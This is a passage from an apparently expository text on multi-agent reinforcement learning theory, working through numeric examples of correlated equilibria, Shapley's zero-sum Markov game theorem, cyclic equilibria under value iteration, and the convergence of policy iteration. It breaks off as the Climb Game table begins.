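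Under the both-or-neither coin, the joint-action values for player 1 in state 0 are 1.5 for (1, 1), 1 for (0, 0), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). The coin produces only (1, 1) and (0, 0), whose values average 1.25. If player 1 ignores the coin for one step, player 2 still invests half the time, so both of player 1's own-action values are 1, which is 0.25 less than the value of following the coin.

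This makes the profile a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by committing to its own policy before seeing the shared draw, provided the others keep to their part of the profile. As with Markov perfect equilibrium, checking single steps is enough. Farina and colleagues write the gain from any stationary deviation as a sum of one-step gains, each weighted by how often the deviating player's new path visits that state, so the total can't be positive unless some one-step gain is.

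### One toss for all of play

Now go back to the original rules and let the players toss the shared coin once, before play begins. On heads, both invest at every visit to state 0 for ever. On tails, neither ever invests. Each outcome is an ordinary stationary profile with its own Bellman equations:

| Outcome of the toss | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both always invest in state 0 | 25/14 ≈ 1.786 | 95/28 ≈ 3.393 |
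| Nobody invests | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.893 | 2.946 |

If the shared coin is tossed once for all of play, starting in state 0 is worth 0.893 to each player before the toss. If it is tossed again at every visit, the value is 1.25, although the players invest with the same probability at the first visit in both cases.

Suppose the players use a new toss each time, with probability $x$ that both invest. Then $V(0) = 25x/(6 + 8x)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1/2 adds 1.25, and raising it from 1/2 to 1 adds only 0.54. Investment raises the value by shortening the stay in state 0. Players who invest half the time already leave fairly soon, but players who never invest stay there forever. With a single toss, half of all plays never leave state 0, and the gain in the other half is too small to make up for it.

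The value $V_i = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r_i^\pi$ is generally not linear in the profile's probabilities, because the average reward $r_i^\pi$ is linear in them but the transition matrix $P^\pi$ is inside an inverse. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) makes the general point that the average of several policies' values usually differs from the value of the average policy. It averages the policies' discounted visit counts instead, because values are linear in those counts.

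A single draw for all of play and a new draw at every state give the same expected values when all the profiles in the draw have the same transition matrix. Suppose a single toss decides who will always invest in state 0. The investor gets 0.5 and the other player gets 2, so each expects 1.25 before the toss. A new toss at every visit gives the same value, because the chance of leaving state 0 is 1/3 whoever invests.

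The table compares the ways of randomising under both sets of rules. Each entry is a player's expected return from state 0 before any toss.

| Coins used in state 0 | Original rules | Both must invest |
|---|---|---|
| Private coins, new toss at each visit | 1.25 | 0.313 |
| Shared coin, both or neither, new toss at each visit | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Shared coin picks the investor, new toss at each visit | 1.25 | −1.25 |
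| Private coins, one toss for all of play | 1.071 | −0.179 |
| Shared coin, both or neither, one toss for all of play | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Shared coin picks the investor, one toss for all of play | 1.25 | −1.25 |

In the fourth row, each player uses a mixed strategy. The behavioural strategy that matches it under Kuhn's theorem invests with probability 1/2 at the first visit to state 0 and repeats that choice at every later visit. It needs memory, so it is not the stationary strategy in the first row.

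### Why one number per state is no longer enough

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines a mixture of policies in the same way, with the player drawing one policy at the first step and keeping it. It points out that there may be no stationary policy that reproduces the result, since actions at different steps are no longer independent given the states. Early actions and the path of states both give information about later actions.

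Under the original rules, if the both-or-neither coin is tossed only once, state 1 has two correct values under the same mixture, depending on where play starts. If play starts in state 1, being there gives no information about the toss, and state 1 is worth 2.946. If play starts in state 0 and later reaches state 1, both players must be investing, because otherwise the game could not have left state 0. State 1 is then worth 3.393.

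State 0 has many more expected returns, because each step the game spends there makes it more likely that the toss came up tails. For an observer who sees only the states, the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after one step in state 0 and to 1/10 after two. The expected return falls with it, from 0.893 to 0.446 to 0.179.

A recursion that uses these updated values still works:

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac45\left[\tfrac13 \times 3.393 + \tfrac23 \times 0.446\right] = 0.893.$$

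If we put in the starting values 2.946 and 0.893 instead, the right-hand side is 1.012, which is 0.119 more than 0.893. Multiplying this mismatch by the inverse matrix from the previous section gives the error in the values. Here that is 3 × 0.119 = 0.357, the gap between 1.25 and 0.893.

The mismatch has a simple general form. Write a bar for an average over the draw of the profile. Averaging the Bellman equations of the separate profiles gives

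$$\bar V_i(s) = \bar r_i(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\, \bar V_i(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathrm{Cov}\big(P^\pi(s' \mid s),\, V_i^\pi(s')\big).$$

The Bellman equation of a single profile lacks the last term. This term is zero if the profiles agree on the transitions out of $s$, so the equation for state 1 still holds in this example. In state 0 the term is −0.119. It is negative because the game moves to state 1 only if both players invest, and reaching state 1 raises the return by only 1.607 in that case, compared with 2.5 if nobody invests.

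Adding the draw to the state restores the ordinary Bellman equation. The game then has four states, (0, heads), (0, tails), (1, heads) and (1, tails), and the draw never changes. The first two rows of the table of outcomes give the solution to the four Bellman equations.

Some learning algorithms produce policies between the two extremes. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, the players update their policies over many rounds, and the output is a correlated policy assembled from all of them. At each step of play, the procedure draws a past round $j$, plays that round's policy for one step and then continues with the version of the output policy that belongs to round $j$. The round number therefore becomes part of the state. In a game of fixed length,

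$$V^t_{i,h}(s) = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha^j_t \sum_a \pi^j_h(a \mid s)\Big[ r_{i,h}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V^j_{i,h+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $h$ is the step, $t$ the current round and $\alpha^j_t$ the probability of drawing round $j$. The value on the right has the index $j$, so the draw at one step affects what the next step is worth. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) also carries an index through the episode and writes the value of its correlated policy recursively.

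### A stationary profile with the same starting value

A single number can still describe the mixture from a given starting point. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for any policy of a single decision-maker, including one drawn at the start of play, some policy that depends only on the state has the same expected discounted visits to every state and action. This policy chooses an action with probability equal to the mixture's discounted visits to that state and action, divided by the mixture's discounted visits to the state. The result applies to the two investors if we treat them as one decision-maker who chooses joint actions.

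From state 0, the game spends 15/7 discounted steps in state 0 if both players invest and 5 if neither does. If a single draw gives each of these profiles a 50% chance for all of play, both players therefore invest in 30% of the discounted visits to state 0. The matching policy, which has the same value as the single draw, tosses a new shared coin at every visit to state 0, and both players invest with probability 30%. Its value is $25x/(6+8x)$ at $x = 0.3$, or 0.893. In this game, the same 30% also gives the matching value from state 1, because the profiles differ only in state 0. In general, the matching policy depends on the starting state and the discount factor.

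The two arrangements still lead to different play. With the 30% coin, the game eventually leaves state 0 with probability 1, while with the single toss half of all plays never leave. Laroche and colleagues say that the value of each state is not clearly defined when the policy has memory. Song and colleagues allow correlated policies to depend on a random seed and the whole history, and they define the value of such a policy only at the initial state.

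Conversely, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that, for a class of models in which play ends, a mixture of at most $d + 1$ deterministic stationary policies can match any policy on $d$ measures of performance. Two players' returns are two such measures, so three profiles would be enough. Two are enough in the investment game, because a single toss that picks the permanent investor gives each player 1.25, the same as private coins tossed at every visit.

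### Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium

When players learn, their profile changes from round to round, so the record of play is a mixture over profiles. Such a mixture can also be easier to compute than a stationary correlated profile. Farina and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even with two players, two actions each and only one player controlling the transitions. If the players may instead draw a whole profile once, from a common seed, *no-regret learning* finds an equilibrium efficiently in these single-controller games. No-regret methods do as well in the long run as the best fixed choice. They work here because the controller's return is linear in the visit counts and, once those are fixed, every other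 player's return is linear in its own policy.

D'Andrea and Light build an equilibrium notion on such mixtures for general Markov games, the *Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium* (MBCCE). It is a joint distribution over states and stationary product profiles, and it works as follows:

1. A lottery draws a profile $\pi$.
2. A state $s$ is drawn according to how often play under $\pi$ visits each state. In continuing play these are long-run frequencies. In play that restarts, they are discounted visits from the starting distribution.
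3. The players see $s$ but not $\pi$. A mediator who knows $\pi$ draws a joint action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$.
4. Before seeing its own recommended action, each player may replace it with a fixed action $b_i$. From the next state on, everyone follows $\pi$.

The distribution is an MBCCE if no replacement pays on average, in any state that occurs with positive probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^\pi(s, a) \mid s\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^\pi(s, (b_i, a_{-i})) \mid s\big].$$

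We average over both $\pi$ and $a$. Each joint-action value comes from the Bellman equations of its own profile, so the missing covariance term causes no error.

In the investment game, the MBCCE with the most investment uses three deterministic profiles. Given that the game is in state 0, both players are investors with probability 7/17, only player 1 is with probability 5/17, and only player 2 is with probability 5/17. Suppose player 1 decides to skip one investment. If both are investors, skipping gains 1/14. If player 1 is the only investor, skipping loses 1/10. If player 2 is the only investor, nothing changes. On average,

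$$\tfrac{7}{17} \times \tfrac{1}{14} - \tfrac{5}{17} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.$$

Player 1 doesn't deviate because it doesn't know whether player 2 will invest in its place. Each player expects $25/17 \approx 1.47$ from state 0. In the game's three Markov perfect equilibria, the two players average 1.25.

Each profile's probability in the initial lottery differs from its share of the visits to state 0, because play visits state 0 at different rates under the three profiles. The profile with two investors has probability 49/99 in the lottery but accounts for only 7/17 of the visits, because play leaves state 0 sooner under that profile.

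The equilibrium test covers one decision by a player who does not know the profile. A player who remembered that both invested on an earlier visit to state 0 would know that both were investors and would gain 1/14 by skipping the next investment. MBCCE does not rule out such deviations. It describes the distribution of states and profiles that a learning process produces, so its incentive condition is weaker than that of a Markov perfect equilibrium. The two conditions coincide if the lottery puts all its weight on one profile and every state occurs.

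The weights in the lottery are easy to find once the candidate profiles are known. D'Andrea and Light evaluate each candidate with its own Bellman equations, then solve a linear program for the weights. They leave open how to choose good candidates in a large game.

### When the averaged profile is nearly as good

In a one-shot game, we can describe a coarse correlated equilibrium as a distribution over either joint actions or mixed profiles, because averaging the profiles changes no payoff. In a Markov game, averaging changes the continuation values, so the two descriptions lead to different equilibrium notions. The *stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium* uses one joint-action distribution per state and computes continuation values from these distributions. In the investment game, the only investment probabilities it allows in state 0 are those of the three Markov perfect equilibria,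 whereas the average investment probabilities that MBCCE allows fill a two-dimensional region.

Averaging the three profiles in the example gives a stationary correlated profile in which both players invest with probability 7/17 at each visit to state 0 and each invests alone with probability 5/17. The Bellman equations give this profile a value of $50/33 \approx 1.515$ in state 0. A player who stops investing altogether gets 1.6, so the averaged profile is not an equilibrium. Under the lottery, if a sole investor skips an investment, the other player doesn't invest next time either. Under the averaged profile, the other player invests with probability 12/17 at every visit, whatever happened before, so a player loses less by skipping.

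D'Andrea and Light write a deviation's one-step gain under the averaged profile as its average gain under the separate profiles plus a correction. The correction is $\gamma$ times an average of products, each of which is the deviation's effect on the next-state probabilities times the difference between the averaged profile's values and the drawn profile's values. In the example, the correction is 0.025 for a player who skips investing.

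The correction is small if either factor is small, so a deviation that hardly affects the next state matters little even when the continuation values differ widely. D'Andrea and Light therefore study games in which the transitions depend smoothly on a weighted average of all the players' actions, such as drivers choosing routes through a congested network or users drawing on a common resource. Rewards may depend on the joint action in any way. With $N$ equally weighted players and a fixed discount factor, averaging the play that their learning algorithms generate gives a profile within order $1/N$ of a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium.

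The guarantee is useful only with many players. In an $N$-player version of the investment game, the chance of reaching state 1 from state 0 is two thirds of the share of players who invest, which for two players is the original rule. With returns scaled to run from 0 to 1, D'Andrea and Light's general bound on the gain from deviating is $16/(3N)$. For two players the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, and it drops below 0.1 only with 54 or more players.

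## Two-state matching pennies: the value of a profile and the value of the game

The values computed so far all depend on a given profile. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's reward is the other's loss, each state also has a *game value* that does not depend on the profile. It is the return that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent it from exceeding. Garrido-Merchán uses a two-state game to show how much the two kinds of value can differ.

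The players are called row and column, and each chooses heads or tails. In state 0 they play matching pennies, so row wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. State 1 has a different table of rewards. Whatever the players do, the game moves to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Column's rewards are the negatives of these:

| Row's choice, column's choice | Row's reward in state 0 | Row's reward in state 1 |
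|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | −1 | 3 |
| Tails, heads | −1 | 2 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | −1 |

In the profile to evaluate, row plays heads with probability 0.8 and column plays heads with probability 0.25, in both states.

### Three values for the same state

Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be row's expected immediate rewards in the two states. Because the state always switches, row's values satisfy $V(0) = x_0 + 0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1) = x_1 + 0.9\,V(0)$, which gives

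$$V(0) = \frac{x_0 + 0.9\,x_1}{0.19}.$$

*The profile's value.* Averaging the rewards over both players' choices gives $x_0 = -0.3$ and $x_1 = 1.75$, so $V(0) = 6.711$.

*The game value.* The game value is the value when each player chooses its probabilities as well as possible. In matching pennies, row can guarantee 0 by playing heads half the time, and column can hold row to 0 by doing the same. In state 1, if row plays heads with probability $p$, it expects $2 - 2p$ when column plays heads and $4p - 1$ when column plays tails. The smaller of these is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, where both equal 1, so row can guarantee 1. Column can hold row to 1 by playing heads with probability 2/3. With $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, $V(0) = 4.737$.

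If row's policy stays at 0.8 and column plays a best response, column always plays tails in state 0 and row expects −0.6. In state 1, column always plays heads and row expects 0.4, compared with 2.2 if column played tails. These rewards give row's policy a value of $V(0) = -1.263$ against a best response.

All three values solve the same kind of recursion. Write $M_V(s, a)$ for row's immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

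$$M_V(s, a) = r_1(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

The environmental average inside $M_V$ is the same in all three equations, and only the treatment of the players' actions changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{profile:} \quad V(s) &= \sum_{a_1, a_2} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, M_V(s, a), \\
\text{game:} \quad V(s) &= \max_{x} \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} x(a_1)\, M_V(s, a), \\
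\text{row's policy:} \quad V(s) &= \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, M_V(s, a).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is a probability distribution over row's actions. The minimum is over column's single actions because a mixture of actions cannot give a lower payoff than the action in it that is worst for row.

The profile is worth 1.974 more to row than the game value because column plays badly, not because row plays well. Row's policy guarantees 6 less than the game value. Garrido-Merchán draws a practical lesson for self-play, where programs train against each other. A program's return depends on both programs, so it may rise only because the other program has become worse.

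Fixing column's policy and letting row respond gives a fourth value. Row then always plays tails in state 0, for a value of 0.5, and heads in state 1, for a value of 2.25.

| How the players act | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row keeps its policy, column best-responds | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1.263 | −0.737 |
| Both play optimally (game value) | 0 | 1 | 4.737 | 5.263 |
| Both keep their policies (profile value) | −0.3 | 1.75 | 6.711 | 7.789 |
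| Column keeps its policy, row best-responds | 0.5 | 2.25 | 13.289 | 14.211 |

The game value always lies between the two best-response values, which are equal only when both policies are optimal. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) use the gap between these two values to measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. From state 0 the gap here is 14.553, of which 6 comes from row's policy and 8.553 from column's.

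### Shapley's theorem

The game's equation defines a map on value functions, the *Shapley operator*. It takes a function $V$, builds the matrix $M_V(s, \cdot)$ for each state, with a row for each of row's actions and a column for each of column's, and returns the value of each matrix game:

$$(TV)(s) = \mathrm{val}\, M_V(s, \cdot).$$

Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game has a value, that the vector of game values is the only solution of $V = TV$, and that both players have optimal stationary policies.

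Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not give this result directly, because it covers matrix games, where the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, point out that a Markov game's value generally lacks this property, because a policy also changes which states the game visits. Shapley's proof therefore applies the minimax theorem to one state at a time and uses a contraction argument to connect the states.

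The argument starts from the fact that changing each entry of a matrix game by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose matching entries of $A$ and $B$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then any pair of mixed choices gives the row player at most $\varepsilon$ more in $A$ than in $B$, so $\mathrm{val}\,A \le \mathrm{val}\,B + \varepsilon$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives $\mathrm{val}\,B \le \mathrm{val}\,A + \varepsilon$.

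Now take two value functions $V$ and $W$. Their matrices contain the same rewards and differ only in the continuation values:

$$|M_V(s,a) - M_W(s,a)| = \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(V(s') - W(s')\big)\Big| \le \gamma \max_{s'} |V(s') - W(s')|.$$

By the fact about matrix games, $TV$ and $TW$ differ by no more than this in any state, so $T$ multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most $\gamma$. Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also covers iterative policy evaluation, then guarantees exactly one solution $V^*$. Applying $T$ repeatedly, which is called *value iteration*, converges to $V^*$ from any starting guess. In two-state matching pennies, starting from zero, the largest error is multiplied by exactly 0.9 in each sweep and falls below 0.01 after 60 sweeps.

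We now show that $V^*$ is the value of the game. Suppose that in each state row plays an optimal mixed action for the matrix $M_{V^*}(s, \cdot)$. Whatever column does, row's expected reward plus the discounted expected $V^*$ of the next state is then at least $V^*(s)$. Applying this bound $k$ times shows that row's expected discounted reward over $k$ steps, plus $\gamma^k$ times the expected $V^*$ of the state reached, is at least $V^*(s)$. The last term tends to zero as $k$ grows, so row can guarantee at least $V^*(s)$. By the same argument, column can hold row to at most $V^*(s)$. Both bounds hold even if the opponent's policy depends on the history, so memory gives neither player an advantage.

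### A linear equation and a nonlinear one

For a fixed profile, the Bellman equation is linear, and one matrix inversion solves it. The equation for the value of the game is generally nonlinear, but the difference is hard to see in two-state matching pennies because the players' actions do not affect the next state. The continuation value adds the same number to every entry of a state's matrix, so the optimal strategies in each state's matrix game are the same whatever $V$ is.

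Change one rule: if both players choose heads in state 1, the game stays there. The fixed profile still has two linear equations, with solution $V(0) = 7.727$ and $V(1) = 8.919$. In the game's equation, the matrix for state 1 now depends on the unknown values. With $D = 0.9\,(V(1) - V(0))$, it is

$$0.9\,V(0) + \begin{pmatrix} D & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(1) = 0.9\,V(0) + \frac{6 + D}{6 - D}.$$

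Together with $V(0) = 0.9\,V(1)$ this is a quadratic equation, and its solution is

$$V(1) = \frac{35 - \sqrt{769}}{1.14} \approx 6.376, \qquad V(0) \approx 5.739.$$

Row now plays heads in state 1 with probability 0.553 instead of 1/2, and column with probability 0.737 instead of 2/3. The game value is irrational even though every number in the rules is rational, so no finite sequence of additions, multiplications and divisions of those numbers can produce it exactly. Those operations are always enough to compute the value of a fixed profile with rational probabilities.

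Shapley's equations determine the values of all states together. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, found a separate equation for each starting state. It uses a larger matrix with one row for each of the row player's deterministic stationary policies and one column for each of the column player's. By Cramer's rule, the value of a pair of these policies is a ratio of determinants, $d/d^0$, where $d^0$ is the determinant of $I - \gamma P^\pi$. If each cell contains $d - z\,d^0$ for its pair of policies, the value of the original game from that state is the only $z$ at which this matrix game has value zero.

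In the original two-state game with start in state 0, each cell holds $x_0 + 0.9\,x_1 - 0.19z$ for its pair of policies. The matrix game has value $0.9 - 0.19z$, which is zero at $z = 4.737$. A computer can find this $z$ by bisection, but the matrix grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states and two actions per player in each state, it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

### When rewards are not opposed

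In a general-sum game, fix the stationary policies of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose rewards and transitions average over the others' actions. Its best-response values satisfy

$$V_i(s) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \Big[ r_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s') \Big].$$

It matters here that the other players are stationary, because if an opponent's policy depends on the history, its memory becomes a hidden part of the state. Bai and colleagues proved that learning a best response to an unknown fixed opponent of this kind is as hard as *learning parity with noise*, a problem that researchers believe has no efficient algorithm. An equilibrium policy needs no model of the opponent's memory, and in the same zero-sum games their algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium from a number of episodes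 that grows only with the sum of the two players' action counts.

A stationary profile is an equilibrium if each player's value function solves that player's best-response equation. These equations are coupled because each contains the other players' policies. In a zero-sum game, $V_2 = -V_1$, and taking the value of a matrix game at each state eliminates both policies, which leaves one unknown per state. The policies can't be eliminated this way in a general-sum game.

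A solution nevertheless always exists, as Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964. Farina's proof starts by defining a map from profiles to profiles. In every state, if an action's own-action value exceeds the state value, the map adds the difference to that action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged.

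Suppose some action in that profile had an excess. The state value is an average of the player's own-action values, so the player must also use some action whose value does not exceed that average. The rescaling would lower that action's probability, which contradicts the assumption that the map leaves the profile unchanged. Therefore no action has an excess, and every player's best-response equation holds.

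Brouwer's theorem provides no way to compute the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives three reasons why value iteration can fail when it uses an equilibrium of each state's one-shot game in place of the zero-sum solution. A one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the players need a common rule for choosing one. Even then, the joint-action values may not be enough to recover the equilibrium policies. The resulting operator also need not be a contraction, because a small change in payoffs can make an equilibrium payoff jump. Suppose player 2 alone chooses between outcomes worth 3 and 0 to player 1. If player 2 is almost indifferent, a change of 0.01 in its payoffs can switch its choice and move player 1's value by 3. In a zero-sum game, player 1 would be almost indifferent too, so its value would barely change.

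### A game that defeats value iteration

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) used these jumps in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* to prove that value iteration can fail. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1 and only player 2 has a choice in state 2, and each can either keep the game in the current state or move it to the other.

| State and action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
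|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because its return is then 9 instead of 4. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send, because its return is then 5.14 instead of 4. If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep. The players therefore have to randomise, although they never move simultaneously and can see everything.

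Player 1 randomises in state 1 only if keeping and sending are worth the same. Keeping forever is worth 4, so $V_1(1) = 4$, and sending is worth $\tfrac34 V_1(2)$, so $V_1(2) = \tfrac{16}{3}$. In state 2, player 1's value is 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability $y$, then $7 - 4y = \tfrac{16}{3}$, which gives $y = \tfrac{5}{12}$. By the same calculation for player 2, player 1 sends with probability $\tfrac23$. These probabilities form the only stationary equilibrium.

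Value iteration starting from zero never finds it. In each sweep, the player who controls a state picks the better action given the current values. From the second sweep on, the choices repeat every five sweeps, and the values settle into the following cycle.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | $V_1(1)$ | $V_1(2)$ | $V_2(1)$ | $V_2(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Keep | 6.10 | 9.10 | 6.28 | 4.28 |
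| Send | Send | 6.82 | 4.57 | 6.21 | 4.71 |
| Keep | Send | 6.12 | 5.12 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 6.84 | 3.49 | 4.49 |
| Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 8.13 | 2.62 | 4.37 |
| Stationary equilibrium: sends 2/3 | Sends 5/12 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4 |

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing an equilibrium of the one-shot games helps in this example when the iteration starts from zero.

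The reason is that joint-action values do not contain enough information to determine the policies. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a partner with the same equilibrium joint-action values and a different equilibrium. For their example, we can construct a partner by adding 1/4 to four of the eight rewards:

| State and action | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | Rewards in the original game | Rewards in the partner game |
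|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1/4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 | 0, 3 | 1/4, 3 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 | 3, 1 | 13/4, 1 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1/4 |

In the partner game each player sends with probability 1/2. Any method that computes a policy from the $Q$ columns alone returns the same policy for both games, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Under these $Q$ values each player is indifferent in its own state and could use any probability. Player 2's probability depends on $V_1(2)$, player 1's value of being in state 2, which is 16/3 in the original game and 5 in its partner. Given both $V_1(2)$ and $Q_1$, we can solve for that probability. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest storing both kinds of value as a possible solution, but do not pursue it. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because solving the matrix game in the optimal $Q$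 values yields optimal policies.

The cycle does describe another kind of equilibrium. Value iteration works backwards in time, so the players follow the five rows of the cycle from bottom to top and then start again, keeping to the schedule whatever happens. Nobody gains by deviating, because each choice is best given the values at the next stage. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a *cyclic equilibrium*. The profile depends on time, so each state has five values, one per stage of the cycle.

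They also tested value iteration on random games. When players took turns, it reached a stationary equilibrium or a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of cases. In games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, at least one of the update rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium in only 74% of cases, while one rule found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

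### Policy iteration

In zero-sum games value iteration always converges, but slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *Policy iteration* is meant to make more progress per round. Each round finds optimal policies for the matrices $M_V(s, \cdot)$ at the current values (the saddle-point step), then evaluates that profile exactly with the linear Bellman equation. In two-state matching pennies, one round gives the exact game value from any starting guess. In the variant where the game can stay in state 1, two rounds starting from zero bring $V(1)$ within 0.0001 of the game value, while value iteration needs about a hundred sweeps to get that close.

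With one player, each round of policy iteration improves the policy unless it is already optimal. This isn't guaranteed with two players, because a profile's value can be above or below the game value. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed this two-player form of policy iteration in 1969, and Van der Wal showed in 1978 that it can cycle forever.

An older method by Hoffman and Karp avoids cycles by evaluating row's policy against column's best response. In the example this gives −1.263, and the result can never exceed the game value. However, each round must solve a whole decision process instead of one linear system.

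In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski tried to keep the fast evaluation and prevent cycling by moving only part of the way from the old values to the new ones. Their method accepts a step only if it sufficiently reduces the sum of squared differences between the two sides of $V = TV$. They published a proof that it converges. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found a counterexample, given in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, with three states and $\gamma = 0.6$, in which only column has a choice. In the starting state row loses 0.707, and column then sends the game either to a state where row loses 0.5 in every round or to one where row gains 0.5 in every round.

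If all values start at zero, column's two options look equally good, and the saddle-point step may pick the wrong one. Evaluating that profile gives row values of 0.043, −1.25 and 1.25. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards them changes the sum of squared mismatches from 1 to

$$1 + 0.121\,\alpha + 1.129\,\alpha^2,$$

because at any positive $\alpha$ column's better option becomes visible and the mismatch in the starting state grows. No step is small enough to reduce the sum, so the search for one never ends. The undamped 1969 method takes the full step and solves this game in the next round.

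Badger and colleagues propose a different safeguard, *Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration*. It accepts the evaluated profile's values only if the largest mismatch in $V = TV$ has shrunk by the factor $\gamma$. Otherwise it repairs them with a limited number of value-iteration sweeps, or discards them and takes one sweep from the old values. Each round therefore makes at least as much guaranteed progress as a sweep of value iteration, up to the accuracy of the matrix-game solver.

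On Markov games with 200 to 1,000 states, the median run time was 2.3 seconds, against 253 seconds for value iteration. The 1969 method was equally fast on these games but got stuck in cycles on some inventory-management problems, where the adversary chooses the transition probabilities. The safeguard adds little run time when it isn't needed. The comparison covers games with known rules, so it does not show how the method would behave when players must learn from samples.

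### How many rounds policy iteration needs

Exact results on running time mostly concern *turn-based* games, in which only one player acts in each state. Both players then have optimal deterministic policies, so the game value solves a linear system. If the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are rational, the value is too, unlike the irrational value above. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that, with a fixed discount factor, Hoffman and Karp's method is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the game, however large or precise the rewards are.

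Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues extended this to a class of robust decision processes that includes turn-based games (*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, 2026). In a *robust* decision process, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set, here one that limits how far each probability can move. Zhong and Ye proved similar bounds for several other kinds of set, and for turn-based games with such uncertainty (*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

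These guarantees depend on the discount factor being fixed. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when it isn't fixed, policy iteration can take more than polynomially many rounds, even with one player and deterministic transitions.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) avoids this for games with deterministic transitions by using a different update rule. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player and computes both best-response values, which bracket the game value as −1.263 and 13.289 do in the matching-pennies example. Each round halves the largest gap between them. To update the policies, the algorithm solves an auxiliary equation around the midpoint of the two bounds and changes a player's action only where the solution improves that player's guarantee, rather than switching to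 the actions that look best at the current values. The number of operations is polynomial in the size of the game for every discount factor below 1. If chance decides the next move at a fixed number $k$ of positions, the method still takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows like $2^k$.

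## The Climb Game: averaging over the other players' actions

Unlike in two-state matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, the players in the Climb Game have the same interests, yet they can still end up far from the best outcome. In this game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, two players simultaneously choose action A, B or C, both receive the same payoff, and play ends. The table shows the payoffs from *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024). The averages assume that the other player picks each action with probability 1/3.

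| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C | Average for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
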